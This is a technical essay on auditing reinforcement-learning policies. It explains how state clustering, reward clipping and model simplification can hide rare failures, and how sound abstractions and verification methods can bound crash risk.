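SMARLA predicted every failure in Cart-Pole and Mountain Car from the agents' Q-values, probably because these estimates changed in recognisable ways long before the runs ended. The monitor learned from the outcomes of earlier runs which patterns were dangerous, so the estimates didn't have to be correct. It can't distinguish a dangerous run from safe ones if they visit the same Q-value buckets.

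One option is therefore to measure danger by outcomes. CAPS shows a failure probability for each cluster, estimated by a small network trained on about 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour. This could flag a bend where the agent often crashes, even if its Q-values look normal. The samples will contain few or no rare failures, so an auditor would have to add failures found by a targeted search. Pranger and colleagues don't need recorded failures because they calculate importance from a model of the environment, but most auditors don't have such a model.

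An auditor can also test what happens if the agent acts differently. CAPS forces a different action in a critical state, lets the policy continue, and measures how long the run takes and how likely it is to fail. For a driving agent that crashes at a sharp bend, this would show that braking prevents the crash. But CAPS tests only states that are critical by the agent's own estimates, so it could easily leave out the bend. The auditor could also test states from failed runs and states chosen at random, but this would take more simulation.

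People can also define the groups themselves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes recent policy graphs that group states by which written conditions they satisfy. Users of one such graph can ask what the agent will do in a given region, when it takes a certain action and why it didn't take that action in a particular state. Auditors can only define groups for dangers that somebody has thought of, but if they define "fast, with a tight bend ahead", they will get a cluster for it whatever the agent's Q-values are, as long as some recorded run reaches it.

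Comparing the two kinds of grouping could reveal some of the others. Zolfagharian and colleagues checked the buckets in STARLA's rules and found that the states in each were physically similar. An auditor could use the same check to look for exceptions, such as a bucket that contains both gentle and tight bends. The agent gives these bends nearly the same Q-values, so starting test runs at the tightest ones would show whether it can drive them all the same way.

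## When does aggregation conceal the failures that matter?

Suppose a cluster holds 6,000 recorded states, the average size when an auditor divides 120,000 states among 20 clusters. From 12 of these states the policy fails nine times in ten. From each of the other 5,988 it fails once in 10,000. The average probability of failure in the cluster is

(12 × 0.9 + 5,988 × 0.0001) / 6,000 ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.19%. This understates the danger of the 12 states by a factor of about 470.

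The average gives the correct expected number of failures for the cluster, and the 12 states account for 95% of them. But it doesn't help the auditor find those states. A second cluster in which every state has a 0.3% risk would look more dangerous, although it contains no rare catastrophic state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of their actions, describes a similar problem in planning, where a plan can meet a limit on average cost and still permit a few severe violations.

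The example is also easier for the auditor than most real cases, because the recordings contain the 12 states and the auditor knows the risk in each.

### States that never reach the recordings

Clustering can't show a state that isn't in the data. If a clean episode lasts 1,000 steps, the 120,000 states that Zahavy and colleagues recorded for each SAMDP amount to 120 episodes. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, and fails nine times in ten when it reaches a dangerous state, it reaches such a state about once in 99,000 episodes. The chance that 120 episodes include even one visit is then about one in 800.

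If the recordings contain 12 dangerous states, they may well come from a single visit, because a car that chooses an action ten times a second passes through 12 states in 1.2 seconds. The auditor then has 12 points on the map but only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell a 90% risk from bad luck.

Even fairly ordinary states can be visited rarely. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) studied AI agents that operate phone apps and websites, and grouped the screens into states by their function in the task. In three apps, the most visited quarter of the states accounted for 52% of the recorded steps on average, and the least visited quarter for 4%. An agent could fail at every screen in that last quarter with little effect on its overall success rate.

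An auditor can fill some of these gaps with states from a failure predictor or an adversarial search. But the survey of world models treats missing data and lost information as separate faults. The recordings may contain a warning sign that the grouping discards.

### How K-means absorbs small groups

K-means, the clustering method behind the SAMDP, makes the total squared distance from states to their cluster centres as small as it can. For two clusters, as He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains, this is equivalent to maximising

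N₁ · N₂ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of states in the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. If the distance between the centres is fixed, the product is largest when the clusters are equal in size.

In the 6,000-state example, an even split gives N₁ · N₂ = 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million. Separating the 12 dangerous states gives 12 × 5,988, or about 72,000, 125 times smaller. To compensate, the distance between the centres has to be √125, or about 11, times larger. If the ordinary states follow a bell curve, cutting them in half puts the two centres about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The 12 states would therefore have to lie about 18 standard deviations away before giving them their own cluster scored better under K-means than the even split.

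The t-SNE map used for the SAMDP is probably too small for such a gap. Zahavy and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to a variance of 1, and a round map with that variance is about 4 units across. If 20 clusters share it, each has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so 18 standard deviations would span the whole map or more. This is an inference from He's formula, and Zahavy and colleagues did not measure it. The third coordinate, the value estimate, has no such limit, so it could still separate the 12 states if the network estimated their values accurately.

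Experiments on other data show the same tendency. In *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006) found that K-means tends to produce clusters of fairly uniform size even when the true groups are unequal. In a simulation with 200 points in three groups, *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) found that K-means misclassified more points as the group sizes became less equal. The paper's own method did better, but at the most extreme imbalance it too recovered the groups exactly in fewer than half the trials.

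He's paper reviews two older remedies. One gives extra weight to points in small clusters, which also magnifies the influence of stray points. The other makes many small clusters and merges neighbouring ones, but its computing time usually grows with the square of the number of points. In the paper's new method, the points around each centre push the other centres away, and large clusters push harder, so the centres don't crowd together inside the largest group. In tests on 20 data sets, the method clearly outperformed K-means on the imbalanced ones. It still needs the small group to stand apart in the features the auditor supplies.

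### States that the network represents alike

A network's activations may be nearly the same in a safe state and a dangerous one. Researchers call this state aliasing. A clustering method that uses those activations can't separate the two states, however many recordings it has.

Training can produce aliasing because the network needs to represent only what helps it choose actions. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) hypothesizes that a network trained directly on its choice of actions may represent two states similarly if they share a best action. For example, a policy that holds its speed both on a straight road and before a blind bend may not learn to distinguish the two.

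*Bad Habits* (2023) warns that grouping states by their similarity under a particular policy may fail once the agent leaves its usual routes. If a car always reaches a certain bend at 15 m/s, its network can learn to recognise the bend and ignore the speed. When a strong tailwind brings the car to the bend at 25 m/s, the activations may look much as usual, which would put the new state in the same group as the ordinary ones. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that a feature irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety.

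### Rewards that shrink a catastrophe

Reward clipping, the 1-point cap on rewards in Zahavy and colleagues' games, also limits every penalty to 1 point. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the agent can no longer tell which is worth more. Similarly, a scratch and a fatal accident can both receive a 1-point penalty.

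Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 100. If it knocks somebody over, it loses 1,000 points and keeps driving. In one state, it has a 90% chance of knocking somebody over at the next step. The table shows how clipping changes the value of that state, and the value of a state where a car has the same chance of a crash that ends the episode.

| | Ordinary state | Dangerous state, full penalty | Dangerous state, clipped penalty |
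|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives on after the accident | 100 | −801 | 98 |
| Crash ends the episode | 100 | −890 | 9 |

With the full penalty, any grouping by value would separate the dangerous states. If ordinary values have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value of −890 is about 50 standard deviations below them, far more than the 18 that K-means needs. With clipping, the robot's dangerous state differs from an ordinary one by only 2 points, and Q-value buckets 5 points wide could easily put both in the same bucket. The car's dangerous state still has a low value because the car receives no rewards after a crash, but a harmless breakdown that ends the episode would have nearly the same value.

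Developers can train without clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested a method called Pop-Art, which rescales what the network has to learn instead of cutting off the rewards. Some games went worse, because unclipped rewards change which behaviour pays best. Another method, which *Jointly Pre-training* uses, keeps the raw rewards and compresses the values with

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

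where ε is a small constant. Ignoring the last term, values of 80 and 100 become 8 and 9, while −890 becomes about −29. The dangerous state still stands out.

Even unclipped values can miss failures that the reward doesn't penalize. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that a driverless car may arrive sooner, and so earn more reward, by not stopping at stop signs. The states in which it runs a stop sign can then have high values and be clustered with states from the best driving.

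### Clusters that forget how the agent arrived

A state on the track includes the car's speed, so it contains everything needed to predict what happens next, but a cluster of states may lose some of that information. Zahavy and colleagues showed this in a maze where an agent walks to a ball and back. On the track, the same loss of information can hide a crash.

Suppose one cluster contains every arrival at a tight bend. One arrival in 100 follows a long straight, and half of those end in a crash because the car is going too fast. The other 99 never end in a crash, so the cluster's crash rate is 0.5%. An SAMDP predicts the future from the present cluster alone, so it gives a car that has just left a long straight a 0.5% chance of crashing at the bend, when the true chance is 50%.

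*Towards Safe World Models* describes a test for lost history that compares two value estimates which depend on the past in different ways. If they disagree, the representation has left out something that matters. An auditor could apply the idea to clusters, although this is an inference and not part of the work the survey cites. One estimate would multiply the transition probabilities in the graph, which gives a crash probability of 0.5%. The other would measure the share of recorded runs that crashed after leaving a long straight, which is about 50%. The second estimate requires enough recorded runs through that part of the track.

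The auditor could also split each cluster by the cluster that came before it. With 20 clusters, this gives up to 380 combinations, which is too many for a readable graph but few enough for a program to check.

### What simplification removes

Rules that make the graph readable also hide failures. The SAMDP omits transitions with a probability below 0.1, so it leaves out any outcome that follows fewer than one in ten exits from a cluster, however bad that outcome is.

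This can hide common failures. Suppose a run passes through ten clusters, and 9% of the exits from each lead to a crash. The chance of a crash somewhere in the run is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%, yet the graph shows no route to a crash. The rule also distorts values. If 5% of exits lead to a loss of 1,000 points and the rest to states worth 100, the cluster is worth 45. Without the crash route, its value appears to be 95, or 100 if the modeller rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

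The moving average in the clustering step can hide the 12 dangerous states even if they are consecutive. At its widest setting, it covers 15 states, so any average that includes a dangerous state also includes at least three ordinary ones.

Model selection adds to the problem because its four criteria measure average fit and simplicity:

- Value error compares one average per cluster with another. If the 12 states are worth −890 and the rest 100, the cluster average is 98, so the 12 states barely affect the score.
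- Inertia usually falls more when the model splits a large group than when it separates 12 states.
- Entropy penalises unpredictable exits. If a separate crash cluster receives 1% of the exits from a cluster of 6,000 states, it adds 336 to the model's entropy. A model that merges the crash route into the main one avoids this penalty.
- The intensity factor favours long stays, while a visit to a dangerous region may be over in a second.

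These consequences follow from the formulas, and Zahavy and colleagues did not test them on rare failures. Baram and colleagues also tried putting entropy into the clustering step, so that a state could join a more distant cluster if this made the transitions simpler. That would make a rare exit even more likely to disappear from the model. They acknowledge that the skills in the model inherit the flaws of the clustering method.

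In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) converted policy networks with memory into finite-state machines, then simplified the machines with a standard algorithm that merges states with equivalent behaviour. The table shows two versions of the Lunar Lander machine and one machine for each of two Atari games.

| Task | States before merging | States after | Score before | Score after |
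|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, first version | 1,426 | 41 | 180 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander, second version | 1,389 | 19 | 205 | 147 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 8 | 404 | 404 |
| Pong | 383 | 3 | 21 | 21 |

In Pong, a single merged state contained game images that a person would consider quite different. The score stayed the same, so an auditor could not have detected this from it. In Lunar Lander, the average score fell, but that doesn't show whether the landings became slightly clumsier or a few became crashes.

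Danesh and colleagues also removed branches, the points where the machine's next step depends on what it observes, as long as average performance did not fall. In Seaquest, they removed all 46, and the machine still scored 2,580 points with a fixed sequence of moves. Their Atari games were deterministic, so the agent never encountered anything unexpected. In a less predictable environment, a branch that prevents a crash once in 100,000 runs would probably look just as useless in this test.

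Their other simplifications are safer for an audit because they start from the full machine and shorten only stretches without a real decision, which leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged. An auditor of an SAMDP could likewise keep the full table of transitions and draw every exit that has ever led to a failure, whatever its probability.

### One failure model for four directions

Pooling can also hide rare failures when every recorded example is a failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained one diffusion model to generate collisions at the simulated crossroads, where a second car can arrive from any of four directions. Collisions with cars from the north are far more frequent and soon dominated the training data. The model did not capture the ways of crashing into cars from the other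 directions, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction.

The second column below is calculated from the collision rates in random testing, assuming the second car comes from each direction equally often. The other columns give the share of known failures that the separate models covered. The researchers also compressed each model, which normally takes 1,000 steps to generate a sample, into one that takes a single step.

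| Direction of the second car | Share of all collisions | Coverage, full model | Coverage, compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 87% | 90% | 20% |
| East | 10% | 78% | 58% |
| West | 2.5% | 43% | 31% |
| South | 0.2% | 80% | 74% |

A random sample of 1,000 collisions would contain only about two with a car from the south. The cluster problem arises here too, because a model can fit the pooled data well without fitting those two.

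Compression reduced coverage further, but a tester who only counted collisions would have thought the compressed model was better. For cars from the north, coverage fell from 90% to 20%, while the share of generated runs that ended in a collision rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the compressed model may concentrate on a smaller set of the most likely failures.

Separate models worked because the researchers knew the four directions in advance. They could not have made a separate model for a kind of failure that nobody had identified.

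### When a rare event gets its own cluster

Some unusual events do appear on the map. The bug in Breakout's emulator got its own cluster because it happened often enough in the recordings and the network represented it differently from ordinary play. Zahavy and colleagues also found separate clusters for the ends of games in Seaquest, when the submarine turns black and white, breaks up into drops or disappears. Every game ends this way, so there were plenty of examples, and they look unlike anything else. These clusters show that the agent has died, but they don't identify the earlier state that led to its death.

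He's formula roughly estimates how many examples K-means needs. If the dangerous states lie 4 standard deviations from the centre of the 6,000-state cluster, about 250 of them would be enough to make a separate cluster worthwhile. An auditor could collect that many by restarting the policy near known failures. Cluster sizes would then no longer reflect how often the agent visits each cluster, so the auditor would have to correct the probabilities with importance weights.

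Training can also make dangerous states easier to distinguish from safe ones. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trained a network to give safe and unsafe observations different internal representations. In a grid world with lava, these representations formed clearly separate groups. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state in exactly one step, exactly two steps and so on, up to a fixed horizon. The probability peaks at one step for a state next to a hazard and might peak at three for a state further away.

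An auditor could cluster states by these probabilities instead of by value, which would group similarly dangerous states regardless of reward. Neither paper tests this use. The probabilities come from the agent's whole training history, so they include the mistakes of early versions and may exaggerate the danger for the finished policy. Both methods also need examples of unsafe states and may not detect a new kind of danger.

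### Checks for concealment

The simplest check is to report the worst states in each cluster as well as the average. In the 6,000-state example, the average failure probability is 0.19%, but it is 18% among the worst 60 states and 90% among the worst six. The auditor can get the estimates from a failure predictor. With thousands of imperfect estimates some will be high by chance, so the auditor should run the policy from the highest-ranked states before concluding anything. (A worst case over recorded states is not a proof about the unrecorded ones.)

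*Small Is Not Dead* (2026) reports a measure of this type for clustering in general, the average error of the worst-represented 0.1% of points. It compares two rules for reviving clusters that have fallen out of use, one based on the number of points in a cluster and one that takes distance into account. On the KDD Cup 99 data set, with 4,096 clusters, the worst-point error was 14,200 under the first rule and 2,480 under the second. Cluster sizes were almost equally uneven under both rules, so a table of sizes would not have revealed the difference. On census data, the two rules had similar worst-point errors.

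Another check is to vary the number of clusters. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) applied K-means to three groups of very different sizes. K-means missed the small groups when set to three clusters, the correct number. It found them when set to six, but divided the large group into four. In *Small Is Not Dead*, raising the number of clusters from 256 to 4,096 on KDD Cup 99 cut the worst-point error by 41% with the first rule and 77% with the second.

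For the 12 dangerous states, assuming again that they lie 4 standard deviations away, He's formula suggests that an SAMDP would need roughly 100 to 200 clusters instead of 20. A graph of that size would be unreadable, but a program could build it, look for small clusters with many failures, and add only those to the 20-cluster graph.

More clusters won't help if the grouping relies on the wrong kind of similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared their functional grouping of screens with one based mainly on visual resemblance. The visual method produced 30 states on average and theirs produced 11, but the actions that agents took within each transition were more consistent under the functional grouping. With it, actions in the same transition were 24 points more similar than actions in different transitions, compared with 11 points for the visual method.

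An auditor can also add known failures to the recordings, rebuild the clusters and check which clusters the failures fall into. If they end up in large, safe-looking clusters, the method conceals at least that kind of failure. If they stand out, the method may still conceal others, because the known failures may be the easy ones to find. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) similarly explains that a list of an image classifier's true blind spots will always be incomplete, because nobody can check every meaningful subset of real images.

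An auditor could get a complete list of faults by planting them, for example by forcing a copy of the policy to hold its speed at one kind of bend. A second auditor who doesn't know about the change would then try to find it from the graph. If the method exposed all of 20 planted faults, the formula for clean runs would give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the share it misses, but only for faults like the planted ones.

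In a related check, Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced wrong merges and splits into 10% of their state labels. The state with the most failures still ranked first in 92% of trials on phone apps and 96% on websites. This is reassuring for common failures, but it is weak evidence about rare ones, because the introduced errors were random, whereas K-means systematically absorbs small groups.

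The most direct check is to test inside the clusters. If the auditor starts runs from random states in the 6,000-state cluster, they need about 1,600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. That is far fewer than random episodes would need, but 20 such clusters would take over 30,000 runs. Spreading out the starting states, as Lin and colleagues do, can save runs if failures form connected regions, because a state close to a safe one is then probably safe too.

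The auditor has to choose how to measure the distance between tests. If the 12 dangerous states are among the 60 furthest from the cluster's centre, one run from each of those 60 would produce about 11 failures. But if the network represents the dangerous states like ordinary ones, they may lie at the centre instead. Spreading the tests over physical quantities, such as the car's speed and the sharpness of the bend, avoids relying on the network's representation to determine which states are alike.

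## Can an abstraction be built that cannot hide a failure?

Tests inside a cluster can reveal a hidden failure, but they can't prove that none is left. A sound abstraction can prove this because it includes everything the real system could do. It shows what could happen from any state in a group, recorded or not, and treats the whole group as unsafe if any member may be unsafe. An SAMDP shows only what the agent usually did from each group in recorded runs. To build a sound abstraction, the auditor needs recordings and a model of the environment, or at least firm limits on how the environment can behave.

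### Why a safe abstraction means a safe system

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) describes the standard construction, which divides the states into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one. It draws an arrow from group Y to group Y′ if at least one state in Y can move to a state in Y′ in one step, and it marks every group that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.

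If no path from the starting groups reaches an unsafe group, no real run reaches an unsafe state. To prove this, take any real run x₀, x₁, …, x_T, and let Yₜ be the group that contains xₜ. The system moved from xₜ to xₜ₊₁, so there is an arrow from Yₜ to Yₜ₊₁, and the groups Y₀, Y₁, …, Y_T form a path in the abstraction. If the run reached an unsafe state, this path would reach an unsafe group. There are only finitely many groups, so a program can check whether such a path exists.

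A crash that is reachable in the abstraction may not be reachable in a real run. Suppose the agent can reach only one state in a group, and a crash follows only from a different state in that group. The abstraction treats the group as a single state, so it contains a path to the crash that no real run can follow.

### False alarms and how to remove them

Suppose a car drives towards a barrier at 30 m/s, as in the earlier example, and covers 15 metres between decisions. Its policy holds speed while the barrier is more than 80 metres away. At 80 metres or less, it brakes fully until the car stops, which takes about 64 metres. If the car starts more than 80 metres away, it begins to brake between 65 and 80 metres from the barrier, so it always stops in time.

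Now an auditor groups the distances into 20-metre ranges. The car can enter the 60-to-80-metre range, which includes distances below 64 metres, where braking comes too late. The abstraction treats the whole range as dangerous because some of its states are, so it contains a path to a crash, although the car never gets below 64 metres at full speed.

The auditor can remove this false alarm by splitting the group at 65 metres. If the car holds its speed from anywhere between 80 and 100 metres, it ends up between 65 and 85 metres, so it can't enter the new 60-to-65-metre group. The car can stop from anywhere in the 65-to-80-metre group, so the abstraction is now safe, which proves that the car is safe too.

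Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this process:

1. Group the states by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "more than 80 metres away", and look for a path to an unsafe group.
2. If there is no such path, the system is safe.
3. If there is one, check whether a real run can follow it. If so, the auditor has found a failure.
4. If not, add a condition that rules out the false path, and start again.

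*A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that a path to an unsafe group shows only that the current conditions are not enough to prove safety. The system may still be safe.

Without such splitting, false alarms can make a sound abstraction useless. For instance, if 12 of the 6,000 states in a cluster were dangerous, all 6,000 would count as unsafe. In the extreme case that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer mention, a single group contains every state. The abstraction then allows any sequence of states, so it is sound but proves nothing.

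*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied this kind of abstraction to neural policies in planning tasks. Their abstraction took the policy's choices into account and worked better than one that ignored the policy. But the auditor needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task, and must supply the yes-or-no conditions.

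### Ranges of probability instead of averages

Arrows between groups of states show only which moves are possible. An auditor can bound the probability of a crash by using an interval Markov decision process, which gives each move between groups a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in the starting group.

Suppose one group contains all the states on a long straight. Depending on the exact state, the car enters the next bend too fast with a probability between 1% and 4%. If it does, it crashes with a probability between 20% and 50%. Otherwise, it crashes with a probability between 0 and 0.1%. The overall probability of a crash is therefore at least 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, and at most 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 2.1%.

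An uncertain Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of probability distributions for each group and action. To find the worst case, the verifier assumes that an adversary chooses from this set at every step:

pₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ μ(s′) · pₖ(s′), over all μ in Γ(s).

Here pₖ(s) is the highest probability of failure within k steps when starting from group s, and it equals 1 in unsafe groups. Γ(s) is the set of possible distributions over next groups under the policy. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound. The model is sound if every state's true distribution over next groups lies in its group's set.

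*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds models of this kind for neural policies that choose their actions at random. The probability of each action varies between states in a group, so the model needs ranges for those probabilities too.

### Why smaller groups may not give tighter bounds

Valid bounds can still be too wide to be useful. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, give the example of an autonomous car whose probability of staying safe is between 0.90 and 1. They prove that, for a widely used way of building interval models, dividing the states more finely does not always narrow such a range.

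To see what goes wrong in a simplified case, suppose a gust of wind has 100 equally likely strengths. The weakest gust pushes a drone into cell 1 or 2, depending on exactly where the drone started within its group. The next pushes it into cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 100 or 101. Cells 51 to 101 are unsafe. The 50 strongest gusts always push the drone into an unsafe cell, and the next strongest might, so the true probability of ending up in one is between 50% and 51%.

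The interval model stores a separate range for each cell. Two gusts can push the drone into each of cells 2 to 100, but neither has to, so each of these cells gets a range of 0% to 2%. The model no longer records that every gust must push the drone into one of two particular cells, so the adversary can put nearly all the probability on safe cells, or all of it on unsafe ones. The bounds become 1% and 100%. With 1,000 gust strengths and correspondingly smaller cells, they are 0.1% and 100%.

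A set-valued Markov decision process avoids this by storing each gust's probability and the cells that gust can lead to. In the example, its bounds are 50% and 51%, and with 1,000 gusts they narrow to 50% and 50.1%. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the bounds of such models converge to the true probability as the groups shrink, if the system is known and changes smoothly enough.

They compared the two models on a heating task, in which the controller must bring the temperature close to 21 degrees within 20 steps and keep it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued model's bounds were within 2 percentage points of each other, while the interval model's bounds had not improved.

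The negative result applies only to intervals built this way, with groups of uniform size and dynamics that can spread nearby states apart. Other constructions converge for some simpler systems, such as linear ones. The wide intervals are still sound, so they can't hide a failure, but they are too wide to rule one out.

### What a limit on lost value still allows

Another kind of guarantee keeps the averages inside groups and limits how much reward they can cost. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, put states in the same group only if their Q-values under the best policy differ by at most ε for every action. They then build a smaller Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over each group, and find its best policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, using this policy in the real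 process loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whatever the starting state. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000ε. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the limit is meaningless unless ε is below 0.005. If the groups contain states with similar rewards and transitions instead, the limit also grows with the number of states.

This limit holds in every state, but a value is an average over chance events, so a small loss of value can include a rare catastrophe. The car, for example, earns 1 point per step and loses 1,000 in a crash, so the auditor has to divide all differences by 1,001 to fit its rewards between 0 and 1. An immediate crash lowers the value by the 1,000-point penalty plus about 100 points of future reward, which comes to 1.1 on the new scale. A guaranteed loss of at most 1 out of 100 would therefore permit a policy that crashes at the next step with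 a probability of 90%.

ε would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to rule out an added crash risk of more than one in a million at the next step. Even then, it would limit the risk of later crashes much less tightly, because discounting gives them less weight.

Even with ε at zero, a group can mix safe and risky states, as the earlier comparison of exact abstractions showed. The limit also applies only to the gap between the best policy and one planned on the groups, so it doesn't cover a policy trained in another way. An auditor concerned with the probability of failure should therefore bound it directly, as interval and set-valued models do.

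### Single decisions, whole runs and all unsafe inputs

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by what they check. The simplest methods check one decision at a time. The auditor specifies a set of inputs, such as every laser-scanner reading within a certain error of "obstacle straight ahead", and a forbidden output, such as "drive forward". The verifier determines whether any input in the set produces the forbidden output.

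Exact solvers turn the network into logical constraints and return a specific bad input if there is one. Solving these constraints is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools pass ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If the highest possible score for driving forward is below the lowest possible score for turning left, the network can't choose to drive forward.

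These ranges are often wider than the true ones because simple range arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, even though x − x is always 0. If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the set of inputs and tries again. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, such tools handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers.

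A policy can pass all these checks and still crash later, because the checks don't model what happens after the decision. To check whole runs, a verifier repeatedly passes a set of states through the policy and a model of the environment. Each step adds excess width to the set, so the result becomes less precise as the run gets longer. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures in long runs as an open problem, since worst-case methods either miss them or give bounds that are far too wide. There are also no standard benchmarks for checks of this kind.

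Enumeration methods look for every input that leads to a forbidden output. They come closest to describing a failure region, but exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. The table shows how much of the unsafe region three methods found, how large their errors were and how long they took. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and in Dubin's rejoin one aircraft joins another in formation.

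| Task | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration, but it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. That tenth could matter more than the rest if the agent goes there more often. The auditor also has to know which actions are unsafe. In the barrier example, holding speed at 75 metres would be listed as unsafe only if the auditor had already worked out that it leads to a crash.

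The tools have mostly been useful for small networks without memory. Transformers and networks with internal memory are much harder to verify, because their decisions depend on the whole history of a run. A verifier that considers every possible memory state includes many that no real history produces, and these cause false alarms.

### Sound groups in a learned space

The number of groups is the main obstacle to checking whole runs. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that, for deterministic systems, the minimum number of groups needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, however the auditor divides the states. Under their formula, halving the typical distance between the paths in the abstraction and the real ones multiplies this minimum by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in two dimensions and about 67 million in 26.

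The accuracy measure averages over all starting states. A safety proof may need fewer groups of states, since the groups can be large wherever the system is far from danger. Even so, the result explains why auditors first try to reduce the number of dimensions.

Zahavy and colleagues did this with t-SNE, which gives no guarantee. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, train a network to compress the state while keeping the abstraction sound. Because different states can compress to the same point and then move to different places, their model predicts a set of possible next points, widened by a bound on its error. They also restrict the structure of the compressing network so that they can work out where the unsafe regions lie in the compressed space.

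Reed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles towards a goal. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the robot, whose 26-dimensional state consists of two coordinates and 24 distance readings. They compressed the state to two dimensions and proved that the robot reaches its goal safely from about 48% of the compressed space. Building the abstraction took an average of 1.7 hours.

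One group near an obstacle contained both a safe run and an unsafe one. An average over that group could make it look fairly safe, but a sound abstraction cannot certify it as safe.

In another test, on a six-dimensional system, the compressed abstraction proved that every state in the space reaches the goal. An abstraction of the original six dimensions took longer than the entire compressed approach, about 51 minutes, and proved this only for states already in the goal.

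The robot is a favourable case because its readings depend on where it stands, so it effectively has only two degrees of freedom. Reducing a walking robot with 26 independently moving joints to two dimensions would probably lose much more information, and the sets of possible next points would be too wide to prove much.

### Repairing a policy until it passes

When verification fails, a developer can use the result to repair the policy. The method by Kresse and colleagues, which steps back from a violation to find a safe alternative, works on controllers that divide the state space into small cells and take one action in each. It changes the action in as few cells as it can and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. It then repeats the safety check, since a change in one cell can send the system into states it did not reach before.

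One of their controllers, for a simulated car, had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to certify the controller.

Some of these cells lie in regions that the test runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues say the repair may have removed either rare failures that sampling missed or only false alarms caused by wide bounds. The auditor could start the original controller in those cells to see whether it fails, then check whether a normal run can reach them.

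For cruise control, they compared the repair with retraining the controller on the failures a verifier found. They gave both methods the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and both produced certified controllers.

| | Repair of single cells | Retraining on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Time for verification and repair | 2 s | 25 s |
| Share of cells changed | 8% | 97% |

The repair took 19 seconds and changed about 13% of the cells when it used only the definition of a collision and tried only full braking. In this setting, no controller was safe in every test run after 200,000 further steps of training with another method. The repaired controllers also earned more reward than the originals, 3,861 on average compared with 2,434, so the repair did not make them overcautious.

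The method needs controllers built from cells, so a developer can't apply it directly to an ordinary neural network. The search for safe alternatives also becomes slow when the fault lies many steps before the violation. The tests covered only systems with few dimensions.

### What the proofs assume

A proof of safety applies to a model, which can differ from the real system. The proof for the car and the barrier assumes that the brakes slow the car by 7 m/s every second. If the brakes are worn and slow it by only 5 m/s every second, the car needs 90 metres to stop. The policy never starts braking more than 80 metres away, so the certified car would hit the barrier every time.

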